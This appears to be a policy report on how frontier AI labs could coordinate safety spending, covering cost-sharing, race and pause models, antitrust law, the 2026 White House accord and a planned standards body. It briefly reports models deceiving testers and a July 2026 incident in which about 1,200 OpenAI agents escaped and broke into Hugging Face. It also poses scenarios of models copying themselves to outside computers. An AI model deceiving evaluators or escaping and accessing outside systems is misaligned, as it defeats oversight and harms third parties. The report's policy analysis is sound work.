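Even a perfect measure of risk would not show why the risk had changed. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on preventing deception, and over the next year the share of tests in which its models deceive testers falls from 20 percent to 12 percent. The spending may have caused only part of that drop, or none of it. The lab may have adopted a rival's published method, a new law may have forced it to fix known faults, or it may have released a weaker model that is worse at deceiving people. Dividing the $50 million by the drop, which gives $6.25 million per percentage point, could therefore misstate what the spending achieved.

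One remedy is to compare the lab with similar labs without such a programme. If their rate fell from 20 to 15 percent, the programme seems to account for only three of the eight points, at $16.7 million each. But if the other labs gained two of their five points from methods that the first lab published, every lab would have improved by only three points without the programme. The programme's true effect on the first lab was then five points, at $10 million each, and it also gave each of the other labs two points. This method therefore undervalues a programme that shares its findings, and the error grows with the amount of sharing, so it would be a poor way to judge a joint research fund.

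Measured risk can also rise when a programme is working, either because stronger models arrive faster than safety improves or because better tests find faults that existed all along. Sometimes the credit for an improvement can't be divided. If a safeguard needs both a theory paid for by a joint fund and a lab's own engineering, the fund and the lab could each claim the entire improvement.

### Comparisons that survive poor measurement

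Policies can sometimes be compared without knowing how many dollars each one costs per percentage point of risk reduction. Suppose policies X and Y each cost $1 billion, and X halves cumulative hazard while Y cuts it by a quarter. Each unit of hazard reduction then costs twice as much through Y, whatever the starting hazard, because the starting hazard affects both unit costs in the same proportion. This ratio changes only slightly if the reduction is measured in percentage points of risk.

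| Starting risk | Fall under X | Fall under Y | X's fall relative to Y's | Cost per point under X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25.0 points | 10.4 points | 2.4× | $40 million |
| 25% | 11.6 points | 5.6 points | 2.1× | $86 million |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.0× | $405 million |

X is at least twice as good in every row, while its cost per point varies tenfold. Similarly, Gan finds the same threshold for taking compute from customers instead of capability research whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent. This is partly because Gan built the lower-risk case by assuming that the same policy would cut cumulative hazard by the same proportion.

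A ranking of policies can still be wrong if an error affects one more than another. If safety research is less productive than assumed, a research fund loses value, but tighter security around existing AI models may not. The direction of an effect is more credible when models with different structures produce it. For example, in both Gan's model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, labs race harder when there are more of them. The two models could still share a mistaken assumption about how labs behave.

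Dollars per percentage point of risk reduction is the least reliable kind of result, because it depends on the definition of spending, the starting risk and the size of the effect. If an error in each could make the figure three times too high or too low, the three errors together could make it 27 times too high or too low.

### A study of joint and separate funding

A cheap first step would be another expert survey. Saeri and colleagues suggest a Delphi study of how effective and practical different mitigations are. Researchers could describe two programmes with the same budget, one joint and one divided among the labs, and randomly assign each expert to judge one. This would measure only the experts' beliefs, but they would at least be judging the same budget and a specified way of spending it.

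An experiment with real research money is also feasible. A funder could choose 180 narrow questions, such as how to detect a certain kind of hidden fault in a model, and give $200,000 to teams from three labs to work on each one. Half the questions, chosen at random, would get joint funding, with the teams planning the work together and sharing results as they went. The rest would get separate funding, with each team receiving a third of the money and working without contact with the others.

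An independent evaluator, who did not know how each project was funded, would then test the resulting methods on models with planted faults. The main outcome would be the share of questions for which at least one method met a standard set in advance. If the true success rates were 30 and 50 percent, 90 questions in each group would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The awards would total $36 million, roughly the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

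Researchers could also record staff time and compute, count repeated experiments and check whether the separate teams' methods failed on different faults. Closely related questions would have to go into the same group. Otherwise, a shared finding could help the separate teams and make the two groups less independent, and the study would need more questions to compensate.

The experiment would compare what the same amount of money buys. It wouldn't show how much labs choose to spend, because the funder would fix the budgets. To find out whether a joint fund makes labs cut their own safety budgets, researchers would need each member's safety spending before and after it joined, with every lab using the same definition of safety spending. Even that evidence would be weak, because there are only a handful of frontier labs.

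## What coordinated investment would require

To invest in safety together, labs would have to agree on what to share, who would pay and how to check on one another. They would also need legal permission, enough participants and a plan for emergencies. Several existing arrangements meet some of these requirements, but none comes close to meeting them all.

### An object to agree on

Labs can coordinate on findings, money, minimum budgets or speed, and the choice largely determines how hard the other requirements are to meet.

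| Object | What a lab must check about its rivals | What it loses if they break their word | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared findings | Whether they publish | Little, since its own findings still work | Low |
| Joint fund | Whether they pay | Part of its contribution | Low |
| Minimum safety share | What they use their compute for | Compute it could have used elsewhere | Moderate |
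| Speed limit | How much capability research they do | Its place in the race | High |

In Gan's race model, a speed limit reduces risk more than a fivefold increase in safety's share of compute. It is the most valuable form of coordination in that model, but also the hardest to agree on. Labs could begin by sharing findings and setting up a joint fund, which require little trust. But a successful fund would be weak evidence that its members would keep to a speed limit, because a lab gains much more by breaking a speed limit than by withholding a grant.

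### Who pays and who receives

Suppose a joint programme costs $300 million and is worth $280 million to lab A, $110 million to lab B and $60 million to lab C. No lab would pay for it alone, but together they would gain a net $150 million. A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the group's compute and 75, 20 and 5 percent of its revenue. C is small but careless and causes 60 percent of the hazard, while A and B cause 20 percent each. The table shows what each lab gains after paying its share.

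| Basis for sharing the cost | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +$180 million | +$10 million | −$40 million |
| Compute | +$100 million | +$20 million | +$30 million |
| Revenue | +$55 million | +$50 million | +$45 million |
| Hazard | +$220 million | +$50 million | −$120 million |

Equal shares drive out the smallest lab. Shares based on hazard would give a careless lab the strongest reason to improve, but C would refuse to join, and nobody can yet measure a lab's hazard well enough to set its share. Shares based on either compute or revenue leave all three labs better off. FINRA, the body through which US securities brokers regulate themselves, provides a precedent for using revenue, since it bases part of its fees on members' income. However, under revenue-based shares, a lab with ample investor funding and few customers would pay little, no matter how fast it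 developed.

A lab may stay out even if its share is acceptable. Without C, the programme would be worth $390 million to A and B, so they would go ahead and C would get its $60 million benefit free. B has the same incentive to stay out, and if both did, A would drop the programme. The labs could agree that the programme will start only if all three pay, but C might reasonably doubt that A and B would cancel something worth more to them than it costs. Membership is more attractive if it brings something outsiders can't get, such as shared computing facilities or a vote on which projects to fund.

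The fund's managers must also decide who receives the money. The lab that can reduce hazard most cheaply may not be the best choice, because a subsidy can also help a lab to race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how developers divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals.

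In their model, a subsidy typically improves overall safety more when it goes to a developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals believe it is. Subsidizing the most productive developer often improves safety more too. But if the developer is only somewhat more cautious or productive than the others, the subsidy can often make a disaster more likely. One plausible reason is that a small advantage brings the competitors closer together, while a large one lets the cautious developer win without hurrying.

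There is also reason to be careful about charging labs according to their compute. In the model, when developers are alike, raising the price of compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as they use more compute. A joint fund can avoid some of these difficulties by paying outside researchers and publishing the results, since that doesn't give any one lab a lead.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

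A lab that agrees to hold back will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop a technology until deciding to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology, and it disappears only when both firms have stopped.

Competition can take two firms much further than they would jointly choose, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. In one example, progress raises the value of the whole market at a rate of 0.3 and wins a firm market share worth a further 0.5. Each firm compares the hazard with the growth in its own profit, so both can carry on until the hazard reaches 0.8. If they decided together, they would stop at 0.3, because each firm's gain in market share comes at the other's expense.

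The hazard in this example starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so when the hazard reaches λ, the cumulative hazard is (λ − 0.2) / 0.4. That makes the probability of disaster 22 percent if the firms decide jointly and as much as 78 percent if they decide separately. Both probabilities were calculated for this report from the paper's equations and illustrative values. Much of the danger therefore remains with good monitoring alone.

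Slow monitoring makes matters worse. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, and the hazard continues until then. If firms notice each other stopping too slowly, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs. If they notice quickly enough, they always stop eventually, though each would still prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh find that the expected overshoot is then at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

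A simple version of the model shows what "slow" means. Let the hazard be constant at λ a year, and let a firm's profit grow at rate a while it develops and fall at rate b while its rival does. Investors discount future profit at rate r. If λ is at least a, both firms would like to stop together, but a firm gains by stopping first only if the average delay before its rival finds out is shorter than

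(λ + b − a) / (r × a)

With λ and a at 40 percent and b and r at 10 percent, the limit is two and a half years. It falls to 15 months if investors discount the future at 20 percent, and rises to five years if the hazard is 50 percent, because stopping is then worth more. These rates are invented. The limits look generous partly because stopping is permanent in the model, so nobody has to keep checking afterwards. A temporary speed limit would need continued checking, because a lab could resume in secret.

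Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop, whatever they do. If the suspicion is strong, every outcome the firms could settle on ends in disaster. If it is weak, two firms that are both willing to stop will almost certainly do so. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects.

In that middle range, faster monitoring can backfire because it reduces the loss from stopping first but also the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. A moderate improvement can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both sides stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it. A common stopping date and inspectors who report quickly would probably work better than rumours that arrive somewhat faster.

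### A pause that becomes harder to police

A pause also becomes easier to exploit if countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which stop capability research but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's methods and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. If it instead resumes after two years of growth in compute, it needs only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

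The agreement lasts as long as monitoring can deter cheating at a price both countries will pay. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Monitors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, so it finds out in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

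2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race, so m cannot exceed 0.056. The response time w must therefore be at least 6.9 months. Compute growth brings it below that level after 18.9 months.

| Case | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
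|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Monitoring that deters cheating is far from certain to catch it. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret advance still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Deterrence works only because the consequences of failure are bad enough to outweigh the gains from cheating, even though the chance of failure is only 32 percent. A government that wanted to be confident of catching a cheat would have to spend much more.

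Matching safety research extends the pause because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. But someone has to check the research, and the benefit disappears if checking raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. The AI Futures Project has argued that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A limit on total research compute would be easier to check, but it would also restrict useful safety work.

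Gan chose the payoffs, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. They also depend on how dangerous the race is. If full-speed development carried a 75 percent risk, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than answer cheating by restarting the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The example also assumes that a country could profit from a temporary lead. A follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after the 36-month pause ended.

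The benefit of a long pause also depends on when the danger ends. A joint 24-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends when either country completes its development. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it finishes too, the probability is still 79 percent.

Leading labs in one country are probably closer to one another than Gan's two countries are, which would leave them less time to respond to cheating. But their government could inspect them and impose penalties, so they would not have to rely on the threat of a renewed race.

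The closest existing checks cover models more than the speed of research. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing a finished model provides little information about how quickly the next one is progressing. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, which could reveal more, but this doesn't give Anthropic access to other labs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

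### Permission to cooperate

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could view a pact to slow capability research as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research. Under the Act, courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and members who notify the government are liable only for actual losses instead of three times the losses. A joint safety fund fits the Act's description of joint research much better than a pact to slow capability research does.

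Labs have also lacked official guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 and that the agencies thought the guidelines, then 24 years old, failed to account for technologies such as AI. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026 and, as Pillsbury notes, accepted comments until May 21. They had issued no replacement by July.

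One submission to the inquiry recommended a 25 percent market-share threshold for research collaborations, according to aicentral. If the agencies protected only collaborations below that threshold, a fund that included all the leading labs would probably not qualify, since three companies dominate the market. Yet a fund that covers most of the market avoids more duplication than a small one, so market share is a poor test of whether a safety fund does harm.

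The labs disagree about whether to wait for an antitrust waiver before coordinating. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that coordinating on pace would require one, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They cite the companies' public statements to allege that the companies agreed to slow AI. The suit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but it shows that even discussing one publicly can expose labs to legal action.

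Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, explains that Amodei's proposed antitrust waiver would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Competition officials are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, comparing regulation combined with an exemption to "moat-digging". Smaller companies make the same objection about market power. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

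These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of coordination. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats if they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq considers that statement a useful model for sharing technical safety information, but not necessarily for coordinating on pace or release dates. Labs could ask the Justice Department now to review a specific fund or exchange of tests. They would be at much less legal risk if a limit on the pace of development were set by law, since they would be following a government requirement rather than an agreement among themselves.

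### Participants and the cost of leaving

An agreement needs to cover most of the hazard, which may mean including developers who dislike the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Broad participation is easier to get when an agreement requires little of developers. Zuckerberg did sign the White House accord, which leaves each company to run its own controls.

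Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it. They can contribute to a research fund and use its findings as easily as any other lab. But they cannot promise to monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model once other people have copies, so any rule for them would have to apply before release.

Chinese developers matter because they are a large source of hazard, and several of them publish their models' weights. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help in an emergency, but it involves no joint spending or limit on the speed of AI development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.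 Brookings (2026) also describes a widening divide between the two countries at that summer's AI summits.

Competition from abroad creates a conflict between sharing findings and slowing development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower takes almost 15 months to catch up, rather than 12, if it absorbs the leader's methods half as fast, so secrecy about capability research makes restraint safer. Keeping safety research secret makes restraint riskier, because it leaves the follower's systems more dangerous. Where the two kinds of research can be separated, labs could publish methods that mainly improve safety and keep the rest secret.

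Participants also need a reason to stay, like the trade penalties in Nordhaus's climate clubs. Labs could lose access to joint research facilities or government contracts if they left. The penalty for secret cheating has to be larger than the penalty for leaving openly, because some cheating goes undetected. If breaking a speed limit brings a lab $2 billion and the chance of being caught is 32 percent, the fine must exceed $6.25 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A lab that announces its departure is certain to face the penalty, so a little over $2 billion would be enough.

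### Agreed triggers and responses

Labs that agree to cooperate may still not know what to do when something goes wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that company policies focus on preventing accidents and include much less on how to respond to them jointly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards, but these triggers are internal and cover each type of hazard separately. A cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems might not fit any of them.

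Uncertainty about other labs can prevent a response that all of them want. Suppose a pause is useful only if three labs join it, and each will pause only if it thinks the other two will more likely than not both pause. If each lab gives each rival a 70 percent chance of pausing, independently, the chance that both will is 49 percent, so no lab pauses. If exchanging credible plans raised each rival's chance to 90 percent, the chance that both will would be 81 percent, and all three labs would pause even if their views about the danger stayed the same. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which investment similarly collapsed when people were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay.

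He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps, duplicated work and plans that depend on someone else's response.

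For instance, a lab might plan to suspend training if its agents attacked an outside company, while its cloud provider planned to cut off the lab's computers immediately. Each plan might be sensible on its own, but the cutoff could also shut down the monitoring the lab needed to trace the attack. Comparing the plans in the registry would show the conflict before an emergency.

Filing a plan takes little effort, so Mengesha suggests giving those who file good plans easier access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a declared trigger occurred. Companies may resist because a precise trigger limits their freedom, and a badly chosen one may stop useful work or miss the danger. Nuclear safety and public health have comparable systems for reporting incidents in standard terms, which is some evidence that the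 idea is practical. But those systems developed over decades, and nobody has tested a registry of this kind for AI.

Agreed triggers for pausing would have naturally applied to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped, and OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other development. Those were OpenAI's own decisions. With agreed triggers, its competitors would have known in advance whether the incident required them to pause too, and OpenAI would have known whether it could pause without falling behind.

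### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended access to other computer systems
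- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. This coordinates procedures, but each company still chooses its own safety budget and hires its own auditor. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it names no standards for the auditors to apply. The accord also sets no speed limit, so it leaves the incentive to race in Gan's model unchanged.

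The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

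If the auditors used a common method and published comparable results, labs would know more about one another's precautions, and a future law could build on the audits. If each company chooses its own standard and keeps the findings private, the accord does little to help rivals verify one another's precautions. The government's new AI task force, which Trump announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its remit).

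### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on September 15, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

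SAFA would address several of the missing requirements. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the plans, lists support for independent testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and auditor certification. Certified auditors would fill a gap in the accord, and common incident reports would be a step towards agreed triggers. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how membership would work. They did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, though models that reached a capability threshold could come under SAFA's standards later.

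The companies' model for SAFA is FINRA, which US law requires most securities brokers that deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine members or ban them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. SAFA membership would be voluntary, so a lab that disliked its standards could leave. Unless Congress made membership compulsory, or customers and insurers insisted on it, SAFA would have the most influence over companies that already wanted to follow its rules.

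### Joint research funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October, the Forum announced its AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The UK's Alignment Project is larger and has awarded roughly $36 million so far. Both pay researchers outside the labs, so neither has to decide which competitor to subsidise.

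The table compares these funds with the other two arrangements.

| Requirement | White House accord | SAFA, as planned | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Controls and audits | Standards for tests, audits and incident reports | Research grants | Research grants |
| Who pays | Each company for its own | Not announced | Companies and philanthropists | Governments, companies and charities |
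| Checks on members | Auditors the companies hire | Certified auditors | Not needed beyond payment | Not needed beyond payment |
| Penalty for leaving | None | None announced | None | None |
| Common emergency response | None | Incident reports only | None | None |
| Limit on speed | None | None announced | None | None |

The research funds avoid most of the difficult requirements because their members have to do little. They are also very small. One percent of Anthropic's yearly compute and infrastructure bill, at the mid-2026 rate, would be about $220 million, almost five times the announced value of the two funds together. If the six companies that signed the accord each contributed $100 million a year, they could finance a $600 million programme without revealing their capability research or accepting a limit on speed.

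A fund of that size would still need people who can spend it well. A rapid increase in grants could raise researchers' pay more than it increased the amount of research, and projects that require the strongest models would depend on the labs' cooperation. The fund's managers could begin with questions that outside teams can study on available models, and require labs that join to provide access to their stronger systems.
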